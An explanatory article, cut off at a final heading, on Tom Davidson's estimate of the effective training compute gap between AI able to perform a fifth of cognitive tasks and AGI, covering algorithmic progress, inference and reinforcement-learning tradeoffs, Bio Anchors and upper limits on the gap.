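# The effective compute gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AGI

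## What the gap measures

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective training compute developers would need for artificial general intelligence (AGI) than for an AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson gave a best guess of 10,000 times and considered anything from about 10 times to about 100 million times plausible. Forecasters usually give such ratios in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, which makes his best guess 4 OOMs and his range about 1 to 8.

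Davidson did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It extends an earlier Open Philanthropy report by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, which used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation would be enough to train a transformative AI if algorithms stayed at their 2020 level. Davidson added an earlier milestone for less capable AI, so that a forecaster can ask how long it might take to get from one milestone to the other and how much the weaker systems would speed up that work. His simulation combines Cotra's framework with economists' models of how automation affects growth, as *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains. The full *Takeoff speeds report*, which the 2023 publication summarises, credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas.

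### The units and the two milestones

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Effective compute is the number of physical operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson measures it in 2020-FLOP, the number of operations needed to get the same result with 2020 algorithms.

If C(x%) stands for the effective compute needed to train an AI that can readily perform x% of cognitive tasks, then

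gap in OOMs = log₁₀ C(100%) − log₁₀ C(20%).

In Davidson's main scenario, C(20%) is 10³² and C(100%) is 10³⁶, so the gap is 4 OOMs. Because the gap is a ratio, it would stay the same if both requirements were a thousand times higher. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, measures the gap between the same two points as a fraction of the distance in OOMs from the largest initial training run to AGI. Its value for that fraction is 0.52, so if the initial run were 10 OOMs from AGI, the gap would be 5.2 OOMs.

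In this framework, AGI is an AI system or a collection of systems that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson thinks the framework better fits a collection of narrower AIs that together cover all the tasks. A cognitive task is any part of work that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much of the work that people have to do on site. A plumber's cognitive tasks, for example, include taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan and deciding second by second what to do next. The definition excludes the purely physical part of the job.

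### Weighting tasks by pay

Davidson weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020, whereas a simple count would treat drafting a routine email and planning a merger as equal. A task's weight is each person's hours on it multiplied by their hourly pay, added up across everyone and divided by everyone's total earnings.

| Task | Hours worked | Pay per hour | Total pay | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
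| Drafting letters | 1,000 | $20 | $20,000 | 20% |
| Diagnosing faults | 500 | $60 | $30,000 | 30% |
| Negotiating contracts | 500 | $100 | $50,000 | 50% |

An AI that could only draft letters would be exactly at the 20% milestone, even though drafting letters takes up half of all working hours. An AI that could only negotiate contracts would be at 50%, though that work takes up just a quarter of the hours.

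According to the full report, tasks such as proofreading a document, checking a mathematical proof and giving medical advice have subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own. The percentages refer to the lowest-level subtasks, which an AI either can or cannot do, so none counts as partly done.

The weights also stay fixed at their 2020 values. When a technology makes some kind of work very cheap, the share of the economy's spending that goes to that work tends to fall, which economists call a Baumol effect. If the weights tracked current spending, the measured share of an AI that automated a fifth of all work could shrink because the AI had made that work cheap. Fixing the weights avoids this but has a drawback, which the last part of this section discusses.

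### What "readily perform" requires

"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change their workflows so that the AI could do the task in practice, and that they could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority.

An AI that proofreads as well as a professional could readily perform the task at a publishing house, where staff already send finished documents to a proofreader as files and get corrections back. The publisher would have to redirect the files and set up some checks, which might take a few months and soon pay for itself. Davidson's example of a more awkward case is an AI that can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a suitable format. If a consultancy keeps its plans in scattered notes and conversations, and converting them would take two years of reorganisation or more staff time than the AI saves, then the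 AI cannot readily perform the task, even though it could write the presentation in principle.

Davidson's post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* stresses that the 20% milestone describes AI that could readily automate a fifth of tasks, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Regulation or caution might keep such a system out of most workplaces for years without changing when the milestone is reached.

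The definition also leaves out what the AI costs to run. Davidson's reason is that computation was already cheap. An A100, a widely used AI chip, rented for about $1 an hour and performed roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, while a standard median estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵, so ten such chips would match a brain for about $10 an hour. The full report includes two exceptions. Heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and the first AI able to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run. In the second case, Davidson writes, it makes more sense to track when automating the task becomes profitable.

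### Performing a task and automating it

Davidson distinguishes between performing a task and automating it. An AI can perform a task if it is able to do the work, and it can automate the task if there are also enough chips to run copies in place of every human now doing it. If an AI can perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world has only enough chips to run one copy, it can automate almost nothing. If people write a billion emails a day, automating email means producing more than a billion emails of similar usefulness. The number of copies needed can also rise as automation proceeds, because workers freed from email may take up programming, and replacing human programmers then takes more copies than before.

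The gap compares the effective compute needed to train two systems, so it depends on which tasks each system can perform and not on how many copies can run. The number of copies matters for takeoff time, the years between the two milestones, because Davidson measures takeoff time by what AI could automate. In the simulations, accounting for copies usually changes takeoff time by less than a year, since chips for running them are seldom scarce. If AGI takes little compute to train, though, it may arrive before the world has enough chips to run the copies needed.

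### The flooded landscape

Davidson explains the gap with a picture from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec imagined human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Growing computer performance is water that slowly floods the land. In 1998 he thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century. Max Tegmark later drew the scene for *Life 3.0* (2017). The caption, reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, equates elevation with difficulty for computers.

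In Davidson's picture, each piece of land represents a task, and its area is proportional to what people earned from that task in 2020. Its height is the effective training compute the task requires, and the water level is the effective compute in the largest training run so far. The gap is how far the water rises between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it.

The size of the gap depends largely on how much harder the remaining tasks are than the first 20%. If most are only slightly harder, a small increase in effective compute covers nearly all of them and the gap is narrow. A few much harder tasks make it wide, however small their share of the total. Suppose one more order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute would take coverage from 20% to 95%, and the last 5% of tasks needed another four. The gap would be 5 OOMs, although most of the economic change would come with the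 first. Davidson allows some leeway by writing "~100%" for the endpoint, but does not say how much of the hardest work a system may leave undone and still count as AGI. Two forecasters who agree about nearly every task could therefore report very different gaps because they disagree about the hardest few.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, show the same idea as a hump along a scale of effective compute. The width of the hump is called the "difficulty gap" and has a slightly lower median of 3 to 4 OOMs. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economics paper, similarly orders tasks by the computation they require. It defines an automation index as the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do at a given time, so more tasks fall below the index as it rises.

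The tide metaphor assumes that AI ability spreads smoothly across many kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this in text-based work. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of how AI models did on over 6,000 tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The study found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of "crashing waves", in which ability jumps abruptly within a narrow set of tasks. It doesn't show how many more OOMs of effective compute AGI requires.

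### Why a fifth

Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but it is high enough to require broad ability and low enough to come before the largest effects. At 5%, a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could reach the milestone. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the world, so the measure would miss much of the transition.

The size of the gap depends on the starting point. If the share of tasks AI can do rose linearly from 20% to 100% over 4 OOMs, the gap from 50% to 100% would be only 2.5 OOMs. The 4 OOMs therefore apply only to this pair of milestones, and it makes little sense to compare them with another estimate of the distance from "useful AI" to AGI unless both use the same starting point. In response to the objection that 20% is arbitrary, the slides also describe the gap without a starting point, by giving how fast hardware, software and world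 output would be doubling one, two, five and ten years before AI could automate everything.

World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and roughly half of it paid for human labour. AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks could readily add a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year, if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. By the same arithmetic, each 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year, so $3 trillion a year corresponds to 6%.

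The $10 trillion figure is rough. It is too high in that many jobs mix thinking with physical labour, which this kind of AI does not replace. But it is too low in that AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced, because it would be cheaper to run, and it would also speed up investment and technical progress.

### Two weaknesses of the definition

Nobody can directly measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform. Benchmarks test particular systems on narrow tasks, whereas the definition covers all AI systems together, across the whole economy. The full report describes its capability measures as mostly "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today", and acknowledges some risk that they are artefacts of a growth model with no firm counterpart in reality.

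Even a study as large as the one by Mertens and colleagues measures only part of what the definition requires. It found that models' success rate on text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. But success on work that language models can attempt is not the same as a pay-weighted share of all cognitive work, and it does not show whether an employer could profitably hand the work to AI within a year. The same difficulty affects the link between compute and coverage on which the gap depends. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists the relation between effective compute and the automated share of real tasks as one of two key uncertainties in forecasts of AI progress.

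The other problem is that the list of tasks is fixed. New kinds of work appear all the time, and AI will itself create some, but the tasks keep their 2020 weights. Davidson's post draws a comparison with 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. Machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. Measured against 1700, the world would have passed the 20% milestone long ago. AI might likewise automate a fifth of the 2020 tasks with techniques that bring AGI little closer, while people move into jobs that are not on the list.

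## Putting compute, algorithms and thinking time on one scale

Developers could cross a gap of 4 OOMs with more chips, better algorithms or any mixture of the two. Davidson's framework treats these inputs as interchangeable, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling the number of physical operations. The gap has a definite size only if this equivalence holds from the 20% milestone to AGI.

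### From physical operations to 2020-FLOP

A forecaster converts a training run to 2020-FLOP by multiplying its physical FLOP by an algorithmic multiplier, which is the number of operations that 2020 algorithms would need for a given result divided by the number that current algorithms need. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software does as much as ten with 2020 software, so a 2025 training run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP would count as 10²⁶ 2020-FLOP.

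He interprets "2020 algorithms" generously, imagining that experts in 2020 receive the larger amount of compute and have two to five years to experiment with it before they design the training run. Anything they would have learned just by working at the new scale therefore counts as part of the 2020 baseline and doesn't raise the multiplier.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers usually fix a level of performance and track how much compute models need to reach it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several such estimates. In one, Anson Ho and others examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance fell 2.7-fold a year, halving every 8.4 months. Another uses the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After removing the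 effect of cheaper hardware, it finds a 3.2-fold fall each year. That figure is only a rough guide to the multiplier because it measures the cost of using models, not training them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of performance. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model's expected score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This lets them compare models that never took the same test. By adding data on training compute, they can separate progress due to more compute from progress due to better software. For example, if ten times the compute raised capability by one made-up unit, and models trained with equal compute gained 0.78 units a year, then a year of better software would be worth 0.78 OOMs of compute. That is a factor of six, which is roughly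 the yearly gain they found.

Davidson's cautious assumption was much slower, at one doubling every 2.5 years, although in his summary he also describes software as doubling about once a year. The table applies each rate for six years to a hypothetical 2026 training run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP.

| Basis for the rate | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Multiplier after six years | The run in 2020-FLOP |
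|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 1.3× | 0.12 | 5 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Doubling every year | 2× | 0.30 | 64 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 0.43 | 380 | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Price of running models | 3.2× | 0.51 | 1,100 | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Combined benchmarks | 6× | 0.78 | 47,000 | 5 × 10³⁰ |

The top and bottom rows differ by almost 4 OOMs, about as much as Davidson's best guess for the whole gap. A forecaster who estimates both ends of the gap directly in 2020-FLOP, as in Davidson's main scenario of 10³² and 10³⁶, needs the rate only to work out when developers will cross the gap. But the rate also changes the size of the gap if the starting point is based on a real AI system, because that system's training run has to be converted to 2020-FLOP. Faster past progress raises the starting point and narrows the gap. If the hypothetical run above produced the first AI at the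 20% milestone, and AGI still required 10³⁶, the gap would be 9.3 OOMs at the slowest rate and 5.3 at the fastest.

Evidence from late 2026 favours the faster rates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He gives no yearly multiplier, but he says that public estimates of the training compute for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, have usually been too high. An analyst who overestimates a model's training compute credits to compute some progress that came from algorithms. Developers disclose little that would settle the matter. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models in research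 group Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

### When the multiplier grows with scale

All these conversions assume that a better algorithm saves the same percentage of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. An expert who reviewed Davidson's work objected to this assumption in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, and rated the problem highly severe. As an example, the reviewer compared the LSTM, the standard neural network design for language before 2017, with the transformer, which replaced it.

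In experiments on speech by Droppo and Elibol, both designs made fewer errors as training compute C grew, and both approached the same floor. The avoidable part of the error fell in proportion to C^−0.167 for LSTMs and C^−0.197 for transformers. The two curves crossed at C₀ = 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Above that point, an LSTM matches a transformer only if

C(LSTM) / C₀ = (C(transformer) / C₀)^1.18,

where 1.18 is 0.197 divided by 0.167. The transformer's multiplier is the LSTM's compute divided by its own, which works out as (C(transformer) / C₀)^0.18. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about the scale of the largest runs when the reviewer wrote, the multiplier is roughly 10. At 10³⁶ FLOP it is about 1,400. Over those 12 OOMs it has grown by 10^(12 × 0.18), which the reviewer rounds to 150. A forecaster who measured the transformer's advantage at 10²⁴ and assumed it was fixed would miss that factor. The reviewer thinks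 advances of this size might come every five to ten years, and that three more before AGI could push the error to several million.

The 2020 baseline already includes transformers, so the example is useful as an illustration of what a future design might do. If a new design improved on the transformer by the same exponent, developers could cover 4 OOMs of 2020-FLOP with 4 / 1.18, or 3.4, OOMs of physical compute. The gap would be narrower in the new design's units, although the tasks would be the same.

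*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on language. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of up to about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times. This supports the reviewer's point about changes of architecture. But when the researchers removed four post-2017 improvements from a modern transformer, it needed more compute but improved with scale at nearly the same rate. Most refinements therefore seem to act like the fixed multiplier in Davidson's framework, with rare exceptions such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

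In the study's reconstruction, two of those changes supply 88% of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The first is the move to transformers. The second is a correction to how developers split compute between model size and training data, after a 2020 recipe by Kaplan and others had given too little to data. The correction is worth more in larger runs, but whether it counts towards the multiplier depends on Davidson's baseline, which generously gives experts years to experiment at the new scale. They might well have found the correction themselves in that time, in which case it shouldn't count at all.

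Tadepalli finds that the gains that don't depend on scale amount to only a factor of about 2.6 over 2012–2023, or 9% a year. Much of what looks like a steady yearly improvement in algorithms may therefore come from growing training runs, which make existing ideas more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues add that progress can look exponential when measured against one reference algorithm and zero against another. A gap in 2020-FLOP has a stated reference, but a sum of yearly gains measured against different baselines is no longer in that unit.

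Davidson himself addresses the problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the gain from better algorithms is a factor of 3.3. But if the company reruns the 2026 training with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2025 algorithms could match that result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is only a factor of 2.5. Davidson guesses that companies do compare models over such short intervals and that the bias is therefore small.

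His concern there is whether AI progress could accelerate while the stock of chips stays fixed, so the lower figure is the right one for his purpose. Converting a training run into 2020-FLOP requires the higher figure, because 2020-FLOP measures how much compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the actual result. Scale-dependent algorithms therefore help developers cross the gap while compute is growing, but help much less if compute stops growing.

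### Trading training for thinking time

A developer can also improve results after training by using more computation each time someone runs the model, for example by having it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best one. Davidson thought this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs. In his main scenario, the requirement would fall from 10³⁶ to between 10³³ and 10³⁵. If the starting point stayed at 10³², the gap would shrink to between 1 and 3 OOMs.

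Extra thinking time also helps a weaker model reach the 20% milestone, so it could also lower the starting point. If it lowered the requirements for the milestone and for AGI equally, the gap would remain at 4 OOMs. It narrows the gap only if it helps more with the hardest tasks than with the first fifth. One reason to expect this is that AI already worth trillions of dollars a year would fund many more chips, leaving more thinking time for the remaining tasks.

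The simulation had this trade switched off by default. The reviewer wanted it on, because the results were very sensitive to it and the case for developers making the trade was strong. Davidson thought the experiments supported a trade of a few orders of magnitude, and that the theory might support an unlimited one. The reviewer analyzed the question and estimated a maximum of about 3 orders of magnitude.

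Replacing training with thinking time also makes each use more expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord cites estimates that it takes about 1,000 times as much thinking to match the benefit of 100 times as much training, or 1.5 OOMs of thinking for each OOM of training. At that rate, saving 1 OOM of training multiplies the cost of every use by about 30, and saving 3 OOMs multiplies it by about 30,000. Davidson's figure of about $10 an hour for enough chips to match a human brain would become roughly $300 and $300,000 an hour, respectively. A company might pay $300 an hour for first-rate legal or engineering work, but hardly any task is worth $300,000 an hour. Davidson's exception for very expensive systems applies at running costs this high, so the date to track is when automating the task becomes profitable.

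If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 3.2-fold a year, as in the estimate Tadepalli uses, a 30-fold excess in cost disappears in about three years and a 30,000-fold excess in about nine, or sooner if hardware also gets cheaper. Thinking time may therefore let AI first demonstrate a capability well before it can readily perform the task.

### What reinforcement learning buys

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Adding the operations from both stages into one total assumes that an operation is worth about the same in each.

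Ord argues that an order of magnitude (OOM) of reinforcement learning improves a model less than an OOM of thinking or pretraining. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more. An OOM of reinforcement learning therefore raised the score about half as much as an OOM of thinking. Since an OOM of thinking helps less than an OOM of pretraining, Ord concludes that matching one OOM of pretraining takes roughly 3 OOMs of reinforcement learning. Crossing Davidson's 4-OOM gap by reinforcement learning alone would then take about 12 OOMs, which is infeasible.

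Early gains from reinforcement learning nonetheless took little extra compute, because developers were starting from such a small amount. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models used about 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Increasing that tenfold adds less than a tenth to total training compute. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

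Kaplan's figures, which the Japanese site oaoage reports in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much that early reinforcement learning achieved. GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical pretraining loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3, meaning it predicts text better, but scores 137 to o3's 149. The first operations used for reinforcement learning were thus worth far more than further pretraining, but Ord estimates that later ones are worth far less, so no single rate converts reinforcement learning compute into pretraining compute.

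Ord's slopes come from one company's charts, mostly for one kind of mathematics problem, and the comparison with pretraining chains several rough estimates together. He wrote in October 2025 and expected progress from scaling compute to slow. Since then Anthropic has reached the frontier with training runs under 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a commenter there points out that the company's largest models may exceed it. Better methods evidently made up for any diminishing returns. Ord's argument is strongest as a warning about measuring the gap in pretraining compute. If getting from 20% to AGI depends more on reinforcement learning than earlier progress did, and the returns to reinforcement learning stay this poor, the gap is wider than a count based on pretraining would suggest.

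Some researchers would avoid the difficulty by measuring pretraining alone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposes pretraining loss as a common yardstick for AI developers. He argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Progress on this measure has been very uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's results on a fixed set of its own code. They found that a logarithmic measure of loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

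That sevenfold acceleration may reflect larger training runs, better algorithms or both. It followed a slow period in which, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. A multiplier based on loss would barely have moved over those years, while one based on benchmarks rose steeply. Two forecasters could therefore place the same models several OOMs apart on the scale.

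### Data and training environments

Davidson lists as a limitation that the framework models software and compute as inputs but leaves out data and environments, the simulated tasks and settings in which a model practises. A model never trained on records of how engineers diagnose a failing turbine may do badly at that task however much compute its developers use. In the flooded landscape, such a task has no fixed height. It might stay above any water level developers can reach until somebody collects the right examples, and then drop below the surface at once.

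Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time when developers adopted reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use. Progress on the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, continued at its earlier rate. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. The same advance in training apparently helped a good deal on some tasks and little on others.

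Measured rates of algorithmic progress also include gains from better data. A method that subtracts the effect of compute and attributes the rest to software will count a cleaner set of documents as a better algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues judged that data selection had improved efficiency by at most a factor of three, but considered the estimate too uncertain to include in their totals. Extending the past rate forward therefore assumes that developers will keep finding better data at the same pace. If the hardest tasks have the fewest written records, the slowest feedback or the most expensive practice, that assumption fails at the end of the gap, and more compute would increase the measured distance without bringing AGI any closer.

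## The upper limit set by the cost of training AGI

With both milestones on one scale, a forecaster can put a limit on the gap without knowing exactly where either of them lies. The argument needs two premises:

1. AGI requires at most X 2020-FLOP.
2. Y 2020-FLOP is not enough for an AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks.

The 20% milestone must then lie above Y, and AGI no higher than X, so

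gap in OOMs < log₁₀ X − log₁₀ Y.

For example, if X were 10³⁶ and Y were 10³⁰, the gap would be under 6 orders of magnitude, and it could be far smaller.

In practice, X and Y are both judgements. Davidson uses his median estimate for X, so the result is a true limit only if AGI needs no more compute than that, which he considers about as likely as not. For Y, forecasters look at the largest training run so far. Its failure to reach the milestone doesn't prove that the compute was insufficient, because a better-designed run of the same size might have succeeded.

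### Where 10³⁶ came from

Davidson took X from Bio Anchors. The lowest of its biological comparisons, or anchors, is the number of operations a human brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years (10⁹ seconds), the raw total is 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest is the number of operations performed by all animal nervous systems in evolutionary history, more than 10⁴⁰. Nematodes, which are tiny and very numerous worms, account for nearly all of that total, as Scott Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

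Other anchors imagine a neural network that performs about as many operations a second as a brain, and ask how much training it would need. Roughly,

training FLOP = F × H × D,

where F is the network's operations per second, D is the number of data points it learns from, and H is the horizon length, the number of seconds the network has to "think" about each data point. Suppose F is 10¹⁵ and D is 10¹³, a figure invented for the example. A horizon of one second gives 10²⁸ FLOP, and a horizon of one year gives 3 × 10³⁵. Uncertainty about the horizon alone can therefore spread the estimate over 7.5 OOMs.

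Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one very wide probability distribution, with a median of 10³⁵ 2020-FLOP for transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson added one OOM because AGI is plausibly harder to build than transformative AI, which gives his median of 10³⁶.

### How the estimate has fared

Bio Anchors is best known for its dates, which now look too late. Its median year for the arrival of transformative AI was 2053. Davidson kept the same distribution of training requirements but added the effect of AI on AI research, among other changes, and got 2043. By 2022, Cotra's own median had fallen to 2040, which she attributed mostly to further thought and conversation rather than events in the world. By early 2026, according to Alexander, most forecasts ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and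 Bio Anchors had given less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by the new median.

The predicted date of AGI depends on how much more effective compute AGI needs and how fast effective compute grows, and most of the error was in the growth rate. Alexander draws on a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox, who compared its assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Most of the difference came from algorithms, the part of the model Cotra had spent the least time on.

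Correcting the growth rate brings the date of AGI much closer, even if the training requirement stays at 10³⁶ FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is 13 OOMs less. Training compute would take about 23 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year and about 13 years at 10.7-fold, so the date moves from 2043 to 2033. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's full model, which also lets AI speed up research, the projected date was 2030. The failure of the original dates is therefore weak evidence against the 10³⁶ requirement.

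Evidence about the requirement itself is harder to find. Alexander argues that events have narrowed the range of plausible horizons. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, and they are not AGI, so a horizon of seconds must be too short. A horizon of years seems too long, since people can split most projects into shorter pieces. That leaves a horizon of hours to days, which is near the middle of Cotra's distribution. Keeping only that anchor barely changes the forecast.

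This is encouraging for Bio Anchors, but the argument conflates two quantities. Alexander's evidence concerns the length of the tasks AI can complete, whereas the horizon in Bio Anchors is the amount of data a model must process before its developers can tell whether a small change to it helped. A model might learn to do a day's work from training examples that each take seconds. If so, success on long tasks would be little evidence about the horizon needed to train AGI.

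Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the report's earliest critics, distrusted the anchors altogether and expected somebody to discover a new approach that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. If AGI takes much less compute than the anchors imply, as he thought possible, the first premise still holds because 10³⁶ would be enough, though the limit would be looser than necessary. The premise fails if AGI requires more than 10³⁶, or if no amount of training with 2020 methods would ever produce it. In the second case, neither the requirement nor the gap can be expressed in 2020-FLOP. Alexander found no sign by February 2026 that progress had needed a break with existing methods.

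### Davidson's arithmetic

The largest training run Davidson knew of used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He believed this was PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Dividing 10³⁶ by 3 × 10²⁴ gives 3.3 × 10¹¹, so the gap must be less than 11.5 OOMs. The *Takeoff speeds report* rounds this to 12.

The 2023 summary has the same two inputs but gives a limit of 7.5 OOMs, which does not follow from them. In the next step, Davidson tries to tighten the limit but arrives at 9, which is higher than 7.5. He gets 9 by judging that AI trained with 300 times as much effective compute, or about 10²⁷ 2020-FLOP, would still fall short of the 20% milestone. If the first figure is corrected to 11.5, this step tightens the limit as he intended.

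The 9 rests on an informal judgement, which Davidson based on papers about scaling and his own experience of using GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he adds that the starting point is probably above 10²⁸, which would lower the limit to 8.

He also tried extrapolating from the economic value of AI, which seemed to be doubling about every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold in the same time. If the AI of 2022 could add $500 billion a year, equivalent to 1% of cognitive tasks, reaching 20% would take more than four doublings. At one OOM per doubling, the starting point would be above 3 × 10²⁸ 2020-FLOP. The limit would be 7.5 OOMs, which may be where the summary's figure came from.

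The $500 billion figure is generous, though, because the market valuations Davidson cites were between $10 billion and $100 billion. With $50 billion instead, the same method puts the 20% milestone at about 10³², which is also the starting point in his main scenario, and the limit falls to 4 OOMs. A tenfold change in one poorly known input moves the limit by more than 3 OOMs. Davidson also had little trust in the source data, and he noted that each further OOM of training might add more value than earlier ones did.

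### The limit in late 2026

According to Our World in Data, the largest training run in Epoch AI's database is that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 300 times as much as PaLM. Developers have therefore since made the increase that Davidson imagined, and with much better algorithms than those of 2020. An earlier summary by Epoch AI listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

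The largest training run may not be the most effective, since some of Anthropic's frontier models used less than Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, the commenter on backslashN's post, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models, but now thinks several of them probably took less than a third of that. Nesov also lowered a guess for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10²⁷ to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

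Two training runs with the same FLOP count may have done different amounts of useful work, even if both counts are correct. Chips can perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, and Epoch AI does not adjust for this, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

The table converts these runs to 2020-FLOP, assuming six years of algorithmic progress at each of two yearly rates, and compares the results with 10³⁶. The lower rate is close to three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and the higher rate comes from Ho and colleagues.

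| Training run | Yearly gain from algorithms | The run in 2020-FLOP | Limit on the gap, if AGI needs 10³⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3× | 7 × 10²⁸ | 7.1 OOMs |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6× | 5 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 OOMs |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3× | 7 × 10²⁹ | 6.2 OOMs |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6× | 4 × 10³¹ | 4.4 OOMs |

In 2022 the limit of 11.5 OOMs barely constrained Davidson's estimate, since he already thought gaps above about 8 OOMs implausible. A limit between 4 and 7 OOMs would rule out the top of his range, and a limit of 4 would leave his best guess of 4 OOMs only just possible. In the last row, the largest run is also within a factor of about 2.3 of 10³², where his main scenario places the 20% milestone.

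The reliability of these limits depends mostly on X. The choice of run changes the result by about 1 OOM and the choice of algorithmic rate by about 1.8, but the anchors used to estimate X differ by more than 16 OOMs. If AGI needs 10³⁸, every limit in the table rises by 2 OOMs and no longer rules out most of Davidson's range.

### If AI has already passed 20%

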